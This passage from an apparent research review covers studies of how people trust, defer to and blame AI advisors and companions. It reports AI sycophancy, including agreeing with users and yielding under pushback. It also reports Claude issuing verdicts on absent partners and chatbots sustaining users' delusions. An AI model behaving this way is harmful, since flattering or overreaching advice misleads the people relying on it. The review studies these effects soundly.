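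Following the wrong advice could still be sensible delegation, because the participants didn't know it was wrong, and someone whose chatbot usually gets trivia right has a reasonable ground for answering with its help. Marcoccia and colleagues disagree, arguing that it can't be sensible delegation because the advice was wrong. More recent models did get most of these questions right in the researchers' own checks. No one has tested whether people stop saying "I don't know" to the same degree when the advice is usually correct.

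The fall in correct answers is harder to excuse, because the advice must have replaced correct answers that some people knew or could have worked out. People got more than a quarter of the questions right without AI and about a tenth with it. They may have deferred so much more than the people guessing weights partly because they could read the AI's answer before forming their own, so they had no first estimate to hold on to.

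### More trusted, but no more influential

The donation experiment in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* seems to show the opposite. People trusted the LLM much more than the human advisor, by 0.92 of a standard deviation, but this did not change what they gave. Out of a possible £97, they gave an average of £25.80 after talking to the LLM, £28.30 after talking to a person and £30.40 after talking to nobody.

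The chat logs help explain this. When advisors suggested an amount, the LLM's suggestions averaged £36.70 and the humans' £35.90. The LLM had given everything away when deciding alone, but in conversation it went along with the person it was advising. It affirmed what the person was doing in 87% of conversations, against 47% for human advisors, and never openly challenged anyone. The researchers call this sycophancy, an AI's tendency to agree with or flatter its user at the expense of accuracy, although there is no correct amount to give away. Participants noticed the agreement, and those who perceived more of it found their advisor less manipulative.

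People can only defer to advice that differs from what they already think. If someone plans to give £30 and the advisor says that £30 sounds generous, the advice doesn't suggest a different amount. By contrast, many people had no answer to the film questions, and the AI supplied one. So people may trust an AI because it agrees with them, without changing their decision. They may also adopt its answer when they have none of their own, whether or not they trust it more than a person.

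The trust ratings also partly reflect effort. The LLM wrote an average of 525 words per conversation, while the human advisors, who were other participants, wrote 65. Professional advisors might have received higher ratings. The statistical evidence that the LLM had no effect on donations, compared with no advice, is also weak, and it may have slightly reduced giving.

### Who gives the advice and how it sounds

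The weight-guessing participants saw only a number, so they had only the description of its source to judge it by. A chatbot gives advice in prose, which can sound like a machine, a professional or a neighbour regardless of its label. *How People Evaluate AI-, Expert-, and Peer-Style Financial Advice* (Kapadia, Chandrasekharan and Saha, 2026) varied the label and the style separately.

The study compared three versions of advice on each of eight money problems, all with the same facts, figures, recommendation and main reasoning. One version was neutral and analytical, in the style of an AI assistant. Another was structured around principles, like a certified financial planner's advice, and the third was informal and drew on experience, like a post in an online forum. The 285 participants, all US adults, saw correct labels, no labels or false labels, and each rated four pieces of advice.

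Kapadia, Chandrasekharan and Saha (2026), in *Trustworthy FinAInce*, describe the same number of participants, scenario design and three labelling conditions. The two papers evidently report one experiment, so their agreement does not count as a replication.

Style affected people's ratings more consistently than labels did. People rated the planner's style above the AI style on nine of ten questions, including whether they would trust the advice and follow it. The difference on those two questions was a little under a quarter of a standard deviation. Without labels, people still rated the planner's style higher on eight of ten questions, and correct labels added little to this preference.

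False labels changed ratings only in some cases. AI-style advice labeled as coming from a planner or a forum scored 0.42 of a standard deviation higher for overall quality than the same advice with no label. Its rating for how well it suited the situation rose by the same amount, but a correct AI label raised that rating almost as much (0.40). For suitability, then, having any label may matter as much as which label it is. According to *Trustworthy FinAInce*, the expert label's clearest effect was to make the source seem more knowledgeable.

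An AI generated the AI-style text, and the researchers then wrote the other two versions by hand. Participants may therefore have preferred the planner's version because it was more carefully written rather than because it sounded like a planner. They also only reported what they would do, with none of their own money involved. Still, the result suggests that an AI could gain some trust by sounding like a professional, without gaining any of a professional's knowledge.

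### Consulting, drafting and acting

People may care about the conclusion of a piece of advice separately from the reasons for it. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026) gave 121 people a questionnaire about their values, then showed them eight everyday dilemmas, each with replies from three AI advisors.

Suppose a father who values the people close to him above achievement is deciding between a promotion and more time with his children. One advisor recommends family time because being present is how he cares for them. Another gives the same advice, but because turning down the promotion now leaves him free for a bigger offer later. A third recommends the promotion because the extra money will help him care for his children in the long run.

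When participants chose which advisor they would want to ask, the most popular was the one that shared their values but argued against the conclusion those values favoured, with 40% of choices. The advisor that matched both their values and that conclusion got 31%, and the one that matched only the conclusion got 29%. Park and colleagues suggest that people may have wanted an alternative argued from values they share. Some of them may also have agreed with the most popular advisor all along, because the researchers inferred each person's favoured conclusion from the questionnaire and didn't ask what the person would do. For example, a father who cares about his children may well think that taking the promotion is the way to show it.

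Participants then considered new tasks and could refuse all three advisors. They did so in 12% of cases when the advisor would only be consulted, 27% when it would draft a message for them to review, and 38% when it would act on their behalf. The rates for consulting and acting can be compared fairly because both involved the same six tasks, such as answering a hostile public comment or screening job applicants. The drafting tasks were replies to friends who wanted advice, which people may have had other reasons to write themselves. Participants with stronger value priorities were also more likely to refuse a draft. The top third refused in 41% of cases, compared with 16% for the bottom third.

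The preference for shared reasons faded in these new tasks, and participants did not reliably favour any one advisor, possibly because a reader can enjoy a good argument for the other side and then ignore it, whereas an agent's conclusion takes effect. But unlike before, participants also could not see what the advisors would say, so the advisors' larger role may not be the cause.

All of these choices were hypothetical, but participants let one of the advisors act in 62% of cases, which is a lot for systems they had known for a few minutes. The tenant might likewise consult an AI about the landlord's offer and let it draft her reply, yet still want to send the acceptance herself. Part of her reason may be the separate question of who would be responsible for a bad settlement.

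### When an AI corrects a human expert

In many offices, clients talk only to a human expert, and an AI checks the expert's advice. Kim, Daneshi and colleagues (2026) simulated this in *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows* with 157 people who played students planning their courses with an academic advisor.

In three of the six versions, the student picked an invalid course and the advisor at first failed to notice. Then the advisor found the problem in a rule book, the advisor asked an AI to check the plan, or an AI monitoring the conversation flagged the problem automatically. Every student ended up with a valid schedule.

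Students who saw the mistake still rated the advisor as less expert and less trustworthy, and were less willing to use the same advisor again. Students trusted the AI about as much when it had caught a mistake as when there was none to catch. It made no reliable difference whether the advisor had called on the AI or the AI had stepped in by itself. Trust in the advisor seemed to fall least with automatic monitoring, but that pattern could be chance, and the experiment was too small to detect subtle effects.

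Dietvorst and colleagues had found that people forgave human errors more readily than a model's. The difference may come from what people expect of the human. Participants in the forecasting studies were judging themselves or another amateur, whereas it is an academic advisor's job to know the course rules.

A firm that adds an AI check to its experts' work can keep bad advice from reaching clients, but a client who sees the AI correct an expert may think less of the expert and no better of the AI. Kim and colleagues think clients still hold the expert responsible, although they measured trust and did not ask directly about responsibility. In their study, the AI was always right and the advisor always accepted the correction, so the students never had to choose between the advisor and the AI.

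## What happens when people treat AI as an oracle?

People ask AI to settle personal questions more often than they realise, and those who donated their chat histories to researchers made such requests more often each year. It is much less clear how often people follow the answers, because most of the evidence consists of the questions they asked.

Someone asks an oracle question when they want an AI to settle something that depends on their own values or situation. For the tenant with the broken boiler, an oracle question would be whether another 1,000 is worth six more months of fighting. Nobody can mark the AI's answer right or wrong the way researchers could mark answers about film trivia.

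In AI safety, "oracle" also means a system that only answers questions and can't act in the world. In a 2024 *Nature* paper, the anthropologist Lisa Messeri and the psychologist Molly Crockett used "oracle" for one of four roles that scientists imagined for AI, in which it reads and summarises a literature too large for any human. They worried that scientists would produce more while understanding less. Personal questions carry a similar risk to factual ones, because a ready answer can end an inquiry that the person would have learned from.

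### Four things people ask an oracle to do

In *LLMs as Oracles*, Cheng and colleagues sorted oracle requests into four roles and paired each with a way of asking that leaves the judgment to the user.

| What the user wants | Oracle role | Example | Alternative role | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| To understand oneself or someone else | Interpreter | "Does this text mean that she is upset?" | Contextualizer | "What are a few ways this text could be interpreted?" |
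| To judge whether something is right | Evaluator | "Am I being unreasonable for setting this boundary?" | Deliberator | "What perspectives might different people have on setting this boundary?" |
| To choose what to do | Decision-maker | "What should my fitness goals be?" | Strategist | "What are some approaches for identifying fitness goals?" |
| To say something to someone | Ghost-writer | "Write a text telling her I can't make it." | Editor | "Here is my draft, make it warmer but still firm" |

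The scheme classifies messages by their wording, which is an imperfect guide to what people want. Many people who ask a friend "am I being unreasonable?" expect a discussion, for example. In two public collections of chatbot conversations, more than 90% of the questions about understanding people or judging conduct were oracle-style, compared with about 45% of the questions about what to do. This may be because people defer to AI more readily about what to believe than about what to do. It may also be because English has few natural ways to ask about a puzzling text message except directly, and alternatives like "what are a few ways this text could be interpreted?" sound stilted.

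A language model labelled the messages. Two human annotators each agreed with 78% of its oracle-style labels. The model was much worse at identifying the interpreter role. One annotator accepted 9 of the 30 messages it assigned to that role, and the other accepted 14. They thought many of the rest were requests for an evaluation, which is still oracle use, or didn't fit any category in the scheme.

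### Is oracle use growing?

The best evidence that oracle-style use is growing comes from 52 Americans who let the researchers' software analyse their histories with ChatGPT or Claude, Anthropic's chatbot. The histories contained 140,834 messages sent between December 2022 and August 2026. Cheng and colleagues compared each person's messages over time and found that the odds of a personal question being oracle-style rose by 40% a year. At that rate, someone who phrased half of their personal questions that way would phrase 58% that way a year later. The odds of asking for an interpretation rose fastest, by 76% a year, while people asked less often for a range of possible approaches.

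However, oracle use stayed flat as a share of all messages. The donors' total messages doubled each year, and their oracle-style messages grew slightly faster, by a factor of about 2.3. The share stayed flat partly because people asked AI to write personal messages for them much less than before, and these requests count as oracle use. When they are excluded, the share rose.

These 52 people are unusual. Of the 932 who started the recruitment survey, 139 qualified because they regularly used AI for personal matters, and 52 of those finished the study. In an older public collection of ChatGPT conversations, from April 2023 to May 2024, the overall share of personal questions that treated AI as an oracle did not change significantly, though a larger share asked for interpretation and evaluation. Men, people aged 34 or under and people who used AI at least weekly asked more oracle-style questions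 in a 2026 collection from 1,058 users. The models also improved during these years, so some of the growth may be a response to better answers.

Personal guidance is a small part of what people use chatbots for. According to Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026), users asked what they should do in their own lives in about 6% of roughly 639,000 Claude conversations. Three quarters of these conversations were about health, careers, relationships or money.

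### What people think they ask for

Before uploading anything, the 52 donors ranked the ways they had used AI over the past six months. When an oracle role was actually among a donor's three most common uses, the donor had ranked it near the bottom or left it out 49% of the time, compared with 19% for the alternative roles. As a group, the donors ranked asking AI for decisions third, but it was the most common use. They ranked using AI to help them weigh a judgment second, but it was the second least common. Only 12 donors correctly named their own most frequent role.

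Some of the gap may come from the questionnaire, which described the deliberator role as "Help me get more information to make a judgment". Someone who had been comparing mortgages could honestly choose that description, but the classifier did not count this kind of fact-finding. Still, nearly all of the donors accepted the analysis as accurate after seeing examples from their own messages.

Afterwards, 19 of the 52 said they intended to use AI less as an oracle. One "felt a little gross" on seeing the results. Another had noticed that they handed over decisions when stressed and wanted to work things out alone once life calmed down. But 25 thought they used AI about the right amount, while 23 thought they used it too much, and only 6 wanted AI to lean toward telling them what to do. The software had described the two styles as "Tell me what to think or do" and "Help me work it out myself",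 and few people would want the first description to fit them. An intention formed minutes after seeing an embarrassing chart is also weak evidence of a new habit, and nobody followed up with the donors to see whether they changed.

### Does it matter that the other party is an AI?

Cheng and colleagues also ran an experiment with 520 people. Each person chose a dilemma from a list, such as whether to ask for a raise or contact someone they had lost touch with, then described their own situation and discussed it over six to eight turns. The researchers told about half of them that their partner was an AI and the rest that it was another participant. Everyone was actually talking to one of three current LLMs. In the "human" version, the LLM posed as a person and replied after realistic delays.

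People sent more oracle-style messages to the partner labelled AI, 20.0% of all messages against 11.1%. Most of the difference came from requests for a decision.

The label may not have caused the difference, because the models also had different instructions in the two groups and so wrote different replies. A partner that lays out advice like an assistant may prompt people to ask "so which should I do?" more than one that chats like a stranger. To reduce this problem, the researchers looked only at people's second message, which came after a single reply. The gap remained (16.9% against 7.9%), but one reply is enough to set a tone. A cleaner test would give both groups identical replies and change only the label, as Logg and colleagues did in their weight-guessing experiment.

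The human partner was also supposedly a stranger taking the same survey. Asking a stranger to decide whether you should leave your job is odder than asking a sister or a careers adviser, so the gap may partly reflect a reluctance to impose on strangers.

The label had no detectable effect on how far participants shifted. When they said again which way they were leaning, both groups had moved by almost the same amount. Participants who had sent at least one oracle-style message had shifted more than those who had sent none (1.16 against 0.89 on the study's measure). The answers may have influenced them, but people who start out less settled would probably both ask for more verdicts and change their minds more.

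Within the AI group, people who described AI in warmer metaphors were more likely to ask oracle-style questions. Each standard deviation increase in warmth was associated with 55% higher odds of asking at least one. Cheng and colleagues suspect that people use AI this way because they see it as both warm and competent. But in the experiment with the fictitious LLM Theta, presenting AI as a companion hardly changed how often people accepted its answers. Both results could hold if warmth makes people more willing to ask AI private questions but not more likely to believe its answers.

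There is better causal evidence on how the AI's own behaviour affects oracle use. Cheng and colleagues reanalysed a three-week trial that had randomly assigned 1,015 people to a sycophantic chatbot, one that challenged them, or a balanced one. Oracle-style messages made up 5.4% of the total with the sycophantic chatbot, 5.5% with the challenging one and 4.4% with the balanced one. Because the sycophantic and challenging chatbots had about the same effect, agreeableness alone can't explain it. Both tended to take sides, which may be why people asked them for rulings more often. The effect is small, about one extra message in a hundred. Oracle use rose over the three weeks among people with the sycophantic chatbot, but a direct comparison showed no difference between the trends in the three groups, so the trial doesn't show that sycophancy makes oracle use increase over time.

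### When nobody argues back

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, had Claude models rate 1.5 million conversations that people held with Claude during one week in December 2025. The models rated each conversation's potential to disempower the person, meaning that the person could end up holding false beliefs, making value judgments that aren't really theirs, or acting against their own values. The value-judgment category is the closest to the oracle frame. It covers people who ask the AI who is right in a quarrel, or whether they are a good person.

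Anthropic found that severe cases were rare, occurring in about 1 in 1,300 conversations for beliefs, 1 in 2,100 for value judgments and 1 in 6,000 for actions. Mild cases occurred in 1 in 50 to 1 in 70. In about 1 in 3,900 conversations, users treated the AI as an outright authority to a severe degree, using titles such as "Master". Around 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some kind, compared with under 1% of those about software development.

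In the worst conversations about values, Claude judged people it had never heard from, calling a user's partner "toxic" or "narcissistic" and telling the user to leave. Users almost always asked for these verdicts and rarely pushed back. The lack of pushback is partly a result of the study's method, because a user who disputed every verdict would be unlikely to count as having handed over their moral judgment.

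Anthropic found that people seeking personal guidance from Claude pushed back in 21% of conversations about relationships and in 15% on average in other areas. Pushing back didn't obviously get them better answers. Claude was sycophantic in 18% of the conversations with pushback and 9% of those without, which Anthropic attributes to Claude's tendency to give way under pressure. Someone who treats an AI as an oracle may challenge it, get agreement, and take that as confirmation that they were right.

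Some of the clearest regrets appeared in a group of about 50 conversations in which users had sent partners, former partners or relatives messages that Claude had drafted or coached. Many regretted it immediately, with remarks such as "it wasn't me". Unlike a verdict, which a user can later decide to ignore, a message is hard to take back once someone else has read it. Overall, Sharma and colleagues found signs of people acting against their own values in 0.018% of conversations. They regard such figures as a lower bound, since people who regret following the AI may never return to say so.

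Users gave a thumbs-up to potentially disempowering conversations more often than to the average conversation. Ratings fell below average where people appeared to have acted against their own values, but the researchers found those cases partly by looking for expressions of regret, so the drop is less informative than it looks. People who appeared to have adopted false beliefs kept giving high ratings. Among rated conversations, the share with moderate or severe disempowerment potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025. The researchers don't know why, but users may have become more willing to confide in Claude, or different people may have started leaving ratings.

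In most conversations, people don't treat Claude as an oracle. Stanford's Social and Language Technologies Lab, which Anthropic allowed to study its usage data in 2026, found that people set the direction in nearly three quarters of conversations and usually adapted Claude's output before using it. Over half of the conversations involved delegating something consequential, so people stay in charge even when a good deal is at stake. The study was mainly about work, though, and people may be less inclined to question Claude's judgment of their marriage than to edit a paragraph it wrote for a report.

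### Does mystery give an answer authority?

In Fortune's *The GPT Oracle* (2026), the anthropologist Webb Keane and the AI researcher Ambuj Tewari argue that people see AI as an authority partly because nobody can tell how it arrives at its answers. Divination often relies on chance. In the Hindu Ram Shalaka, a person puts a finger on a random square in a grid of 225, then counts from there by a fixed rule to find a verse of scripture. In Christian bibliomancy, a person opens the Bible at random and takes the passage as a reply. The answer seems disinterested because it was chosen by chance, and it seems to come from beyond human limits because nobody can explain how it connects with the question.

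People ask machines moral questions when they can. Ask Delphi, a website that gave AI judgments on ethical questions, received 3 million queries within a few weeks in 2021, although its designers said they did not intend it to be a moral authority.

If an AI's authority comes from mystery, explaining how an LLM works should weaken that authority. The "machine" video in the Theta experiment explained this, but it made viewers warier only of answers that contradicted themselves. The questions were trivia, though, and people have more ordinary reasons than mystery to believe an AI about trivia, so the result is only weak evidence against Keane and Tewari's argument.

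Consulting an LLM is less like divination in what the asker has to do. Cheng and colleagues point out that much of the benefit of consulting an oracle came from putting the question into words and interpreting an ambiguous reply. Tossing a coin can help in the same way, because people's feelings about the result reflect what they already preferred. If the tenant tosses a coin, gets "accept" and is disappointed, she has learned that she would rather not accept. An LLM gives a specific and confident answer, which leaves her less to interpret. Its answer also isn't impartial like a coin toss, since it is based on her account of the winter and may simply favour her side. She could still use the reply as she would a coin, by noticing whether it disappoints her.

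### The case for letting the oracle decide

When two options are close in value, getting an answer can matter more than getting the better one. Suppose that accepting the landlord's offer is worth 3,000 to the tenant, and that fighting on is worth 2,950 after allowing for the stress and the risk. The wrong choice would leave her 50 worse off, and another month of lying awake over the decision could easily do her more harm than that. AI is also easy to reach. Of the 52 donors, 81% said they took personal questions to it because it was available when they needed it, and 58% because it felt less judgmental than a person.

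The AI's answer may also be better than the one the person would have reached alone, since people are often poor judges of their own quarrels and moods. Anthropic describes a user who asked whether their texts were anxious and clingy. Claude Opus 4.7 replied that the texts were not clingy, but that the user had been describing anxious thoughts throughout the conversation. This direct answer to an interpreter question was probably more useful than a list of ways to read a text message. Other users said they turned to Claude because they could not reach or afford a professional, so some of them might otherwise have had no advice.

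The AI's advantage is uneven, however. It may know more than the tenant about tribunals and may notice things in what she writes, but it knows how much she dreads another six months only from what she says. In a quarrel it hears one side. Claude was sycophantic in 25% of conversations about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality, compared with 9% of guidance conversations overall, so it is less reliable than usual on subjects where people may badly want a verdict. (Anthropic says newer models do this less.)

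Sharma and colleagues consider people who defer disempowered only if they end up with false beliefs, borrowed values or actions that don't fit their own values. By this definition, children who defer to parents and patients who defer to doctors are not necessarily disempowered. Mühlhoff (2026) takes a stricter view in *New open-access article*, a summary of his paper on delegation and moral abdication. He classifies uses of LLMs by how much judgment the user delegates and how much control the user keeps over the knowledge behind the answer. He considers LLM use ethically defensible only as tool use, in which people judge independently and can justify the decision and take responsibility for it. Otherwise, delegation threatens to become moral abdication. "Tool use" here refers to how people behave, so someone who calls ChatGPT a tool could still fall short of it.

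Mühlhoff's two case studies are automated grading and the termination of contracts in public administration, where the decision affects someone other than the person using the AI. His standard is most convincing in these cases, because teachers owe it to pupils to be able to explain their marks. The tenant doesn't owe anyone an explanation for accepting 3,000, so if she has thought about it and lets the AI break a tie, she doesn't seem to have wronged anyone.

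A journalist asked the AI researcher Joanna Bryson about presidents who consult a chatbot or display its answer to support a political argument. In *Can a president consult an AI oracle?*, Bryson (2026) replied that the more important someone's decisions are, the more they need a network around them that holds their power to account. She also recommends checking the sources a chatbot gives, since it may not have based its answer on them. When she can't easily get what she wants from one model, she tries several independent ones, preferably from different countries. Trying several models would help ordinary users too, because they have to use their own judgment when the answers differ. On questions of value, though, the models may agree simply because their makers trained them in similar ways.

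### Making replies less oracular

Cheng and colleagues tested two ways to make an LLM leave more of a question for the user to answer. They call a reply oracular if it supplies the interpretation, decision or script. If someone asks "Should I do a PhD?", advising them to do one is oracular, even with supporting evidence, but giving facts about PhD programmes or helping them reflect is not.

One method adds a description of the user's goal to the prompt. Telling the model that the user wanted to work the matter out for themselves made its replies less oracular, while telling it that the user wanted a fast answer made them more oracular. In another version, the model first guessed the goal itself. The three large commercial models guessed that the user wanted a fast answer 47% to 58% of the time, and the four small open-weight models did so at most 8% of the time. A general instruction to consider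 the user's long-term goals had little effect.

The other method retrains the model with direct preference optimisation, which uses pairs of replies to make the model more likely to produce the preferred one. The researchers used 6,821 messages, each with its original oracular reply and a less oracular, preferred one. On the small open-weight models, the only ones they could retrain, this worked about as well as changing the prompt.

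With both methods, the models that became least oracular also scored lowest on an automated measure of quality, which tends to penalise clarifying questions because they are less immediately helpful. In a comparison with 198 participants, those who simply chose the reply they preferred picked the retrained model's version 46% of the time. Those who chose with the aim of reasoning for themselves picked it 53% of the time, which is not reliably different from half, even though it was designed to serve that aim. However, participants were judging replies to other people's questions and were not affected by the answers. The researchers also did not test whether users who receive fewer verdicts stop asking for them or take the question to another chatbot.

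## What happens when people treat AI as a companion?

People can grow very fond of an AI companion, but it is unclear whether this makes them more likely to follow its advice. The main long-term studies measured loneliness and dependence, not deference. The clearest evidence about blame comes from two occasions when a company changed or withdrew a companion and users blamed the company.

Some people treat AI as a companion without describing it that way. *Attachment Styles and AI Chatbot Interactions* (2026) cites a study in which 92.9% of students showed companion-style behaviour in their chat logs, but only 11.8% said they used AI for companionship. The size of that gap depends on what the researchers counted as companion-style behaviour, since a friendly tone is weak evidence of a bond. Still, surveys that rely on people's own descriptions will probably miss many who treat AI as a companion.

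### Could closeness lead to deference?

Suppose the tenant has talked to the same chatbot every evening since the boiler broke, and it now tells her to take the 3,000. She might give this advice extra weight because disagreeing with a friend is unpleasant, or because she has confided so much that the advice seems made for her. If the advice turns out badly, she might also forgive the chatbot as she would a friend, and ask it again. These effects are plausible, but researchers have tested only parts of this account.

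Attachment may make it harder for people to disagree with a chatbot, but this is mostly a hypothesis. *Can Generative AI Chatbots Emulate Human Connection?* describes companion bots that appear needy, which can leave users feeling obliged to look after them. It also reports a survey of 123 Replika users in which those who rated the relationship more highly showed more signs of dependence, including withdrawal symptoms. Users who would miss a chatbot badly may avoid arguing with it. But if they expect it to stay friendly whatever they say, they may find it easier to contradict than a human friend.

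Survey research comes closest to linking attachment with deference. *The effects of responsiveness, perceived warmth, and anthropomorphism on university students' use*, a study of AI for learning support, treats attachment as something that can form before people judge whether a system is reliable, and that then makes them more willing to rely on its recommendations. But saying on a questionnaire that you are willing to rely on advice isn't the same as following it. Getting good answers from a chatbot may also make a student both fonder of it and more willing to rely on it, without the fondness affecting that willingness.

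*Human-like conversational agents as social partners*, a review of research on such systems, expresses more confidence that people confide in humanlike AI than in its conclusions about lasting relief from loneliness or the risk of dependency. Whether confiding makes people defer is a separate question. If it does, some of that deference could be sensible, because a chatbot that knows about the tenant's overdraft and her asthma can give better advice than one that knows only the size of the offer. To separate the effect of feeling known from the benefit of better-informed advice, an experiment would have to give people equally good advice whether or not they had confided first.

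Forgiveness is the least certain step. Dietvorst and colleagues found that people forgave human errors more readily than a statistical model's, so a companion that seems human might get the same leniency. However, *Emotional Dependency and Parasocial Grief Following the Alteration or Loss*, a systematic review, includes a Norwegian interview study of 25 Replika users in which updates and technical glitches destroyed trust and forced people to abandon the relationship. People may find it harder to forgive a companion that suddenly behaves like someone else than one that gets a fact wrong.

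*Tool or Companion?* (Maurich Novelli, Shergill and Teixeira, 2026) describes a study of chat logs from people who had experienced delusional thinking while talking to chatbots. Users influenced the chatbot's replies strongly but briefly, while the chatbot's influence on users lasted longer. Over long conversations, the delusions grew mainly because the chatbot stayed consistent with what it had already said. This shows that an AI can help sustain a belief over many exchanges. However, the logs came from people who had become delusional, and they don't separate the effect of feeling close to the chatbot from the effect of talking to it for a very long time.

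The companion video in the Theta experiment hardly changed how often people accepted an AI's answers, but a five-minute video can't create the kind of bond that forms over months.

### What people expect of a friend and a coach

People seem to want different things from a friendly chatbot than from a professional one, and this could affect what they count as a failure. In *When AI Gives Advice*, Kumar, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked 148 undergraduates to imagine messaging a chatbot about a personal problem. Each student considered a "Friend/Companion" bot and a "Coach/Counselor" bot in random order, and picked the three to five qualities that mattered most in each.

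For the friend, students tended to choose warmth, humour, playfulness, a show of personality and help understanding their emotions. For the coach, they chose goal-focused guidance, professionalism, reliability, safety and adaptability to their needs. They wanted both bots to listen. Some of the contrast comes from the researchers' descriptions of the friend as warm and the coach as structured and goal-oriented. The descriptions did not mention reliability, but students still associated it with the coach.

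If people apply these expectations to real advice, they may forgive an AI friend for bad advice more readily than an AI coach. The coach would have failed at its job, while the friend may still have provided the warmth and understanding they wanted. But they wouldn't necessarily follow the friend's advice, since they might enjoy its company and take their legal questions elsewhere.

Students also ranked the two bots against an ordinary chatbot such as ChatGPT as a source of personal advice. The coach was a minority choice at every level of trust in AI. Those who trusted AI most leaned toward the friend, while those who trusted it least preferred the ordinary chatbot. So if companion users turn out to defer more than others, it may be because people who already trust AI are the ones who choose a companion. Preference for the friend also rose with students' well-being, which doesn't fit the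 idea that AI friends appeal mainly to unhappy people. (These students were choosing between imaginary bots, however, and those who actually spend their evenings with one may be quite different.)

### Loneliness and dependence over weeks and months

In the largest of the randomised trials, researchers from OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab followed 981 people who exchanged more than 300,000 messages with ChatGPT over four weeks (Fang et al., 2025, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*). They randomly assigned participants to use text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to have personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations.

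Voice conversations at first seemed to reduce loneliness and dependence compared with text, but this advantage shrank among heavy users, especially with the neutral voice. Personal conversations slightly increased loneliness compared with open-ended ones, but tended to lower emotional dependence. Because the two outcomes moved in opposite directions, neither can be used to measure the other, and there is even less reason to use either as a measure of deference.

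People who used the chatbot more each day were lonelier, more dependent and less sociable with other people. But the researchers did not assign the amount of use, so lonely people may have talked to it more. As *Chatbot Use Creates Emotional Bonds* points out, the trial also had no group that went without ChatGPT. It can compare voice with text but can't show whether four weeks of either made people more or less lonely than they would otherwise have been.

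A smaller trial did include people who did not use a chatbot. For *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), researchers assigned people to chat with Replika or play word games for three weeks. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) gives the sample as 183 and reports that the word games proved more habit-forming than the companion over the four weeks after the trial. This counts against the view that companion apps are addictive for everybody. But the participants had not sought out a companion, and a product can hold little appeal for most people while a few find it very hard to give up.

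SmarterArticles' *No Better Than a Notebook* (2026) describes a two-week study of nearly 300 first-semester students by Ruo-Ning Li and colleagues at the University of British Columbia. One group texted a randomly chosen fellow student, another chatted daily with a highly supportive AI companion, and a third wrote one sentence a day in a journal. Only the students who texted a person became less lonely. Those who talked to the AI did no better than those who kept the journal.

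Shorter experiments have had more favourable results. Moen (2026), in *do ai companions make loneliness worse?*, an article published by a company that has its own app, says that a single session with a companion reduced loneliness about as much as talking to a person. The short-term and longer-term findings are compatible if the relief is real but doesn't last. Moen also describes a 12-month study of more than 2,000 adults in which use of social chatbots predicted later loneliness and loneliness predicted later use. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* describes a meta-analysis of 21 papers that also found links in both directions.

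These patterns also make it hard to interpret studies that compare users. A paper by Yutong Zhang and colleagues, published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in August 2026, found that the people who disclosed most to AI companions had the lowest well-being, especially if they had few people to talk to. SmarterArticles' *Social Junk Food* (2026) presents this as a reversal of the rule that opening up brings people closer and does them good, but someone whose life is going badly has more to confide and may have nobody else to tell. HIIT's *AI companions can comfort lonely users but may deepen distress over time* describes interviews in which active users of AI companions often said they had turned to one during loneliness, grief or a break-up. The same research, at Aalto University, found more signs of loneliness, depression and suicidal thoughts in Replika users' Reddit posts than in comparison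 groups' posts.

"Dependence" is also ambiguous. According to the scoping review on mental health harms, some questionnaires on "AI dependence" may mix emotional with functional dependence. A programmer who can't work when the chatbot is down and a widower who can't sleep without talking to it could both score highly. Neither score would show whether they accept doubtful answers from the chatbot, since the programmer might test every line of code it writes and the widower might never ask it for advice.

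*Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), OpenAI's account of the joint trial, lists loneliness, socialising, emotional dependence and problematic use as the outcomes the researchers registered in advance. None of these measures deference, so even a very large trial with these outcomes can't show whether companionship affects it. The researchers could have tested this by adding a task at the end that measured the weight of advice. If people with the engaging voice had moved 55% of the way toward the advice and people with text 40%, for example, that would have been evidence that a more companionable chatbot has more influence.

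### Whom do users blame when a companion changes?

In February 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered Replika to stop processing Italians' data, citing reports that minors could see sexual content. Replika's maker, Luka, responded by removing erotic roleplay for everyone. Companions that had flirted with users now replied, "let's change the subject". *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2024) recounts that users wrote of heartbreak and sexual rejection, and that moderators of a Reddit forum posted links to suicide prevention hotlines. On 24 March, Luka let people who had joined before February restore their original companions.

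De Freitas and colleagues explain these reactions by how people think about identity. People expect a friend's personality to stay roughly the same, so when it changes abruptly, they may conclude that something else has replaced their friend. In a survey, active Replika users said they felt closer to their companion than to their best human friend, but the researchers recruited them from Replika forums, where the most devoted users gather.

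OpenAI provoked a similar reaction in August 2025, when it made GPT-5 the default in ChatGPT and removed most users' access to GPT-4o, an older model that many found warmer. A later analysis by De Freitas and colleagues covered 54,861 Reddit posts from the 30 days before and after each change. Boles (2026), in *Chatbot attachment issues*, reports the results:

| | Replika, 2023 | ChatGPT, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
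| Negative posts before the change | 13% | 20% |
| Negative posts after the change | 38% | 33% |
| Posts about loss that also mentioned mental health | About 20% | About 15% |

Users of both products wrote that the chatbot was "gone" or had become "someone else", and their posts expressed more sadness and anger about the loss. These posts can't establish a clinical diagnosis, and people who post on these forums are probably more involved than most users. But negative posts increased more on the forum for Replika, a product designed for close relationships, than on the one for ChatGPT, which OpenAI sells as a general assistant.

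When a company withdraws an AI companion, some users blame the company rather than the model they loved. Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, studied 1,482 English posts on X that used the hashtag #Keep4o over nine days. One user asked others not to hate GPT-5, because it was not at fault for OpenAI's greed. Another offered to forgive OpenAI if it kept GPT-4o for good. Some users did criticize GPT-5, complaining that it ignored their feelings and deflected blame. These are individual posts, so they don't show how many users separated the model they loved from the company that controlled it.

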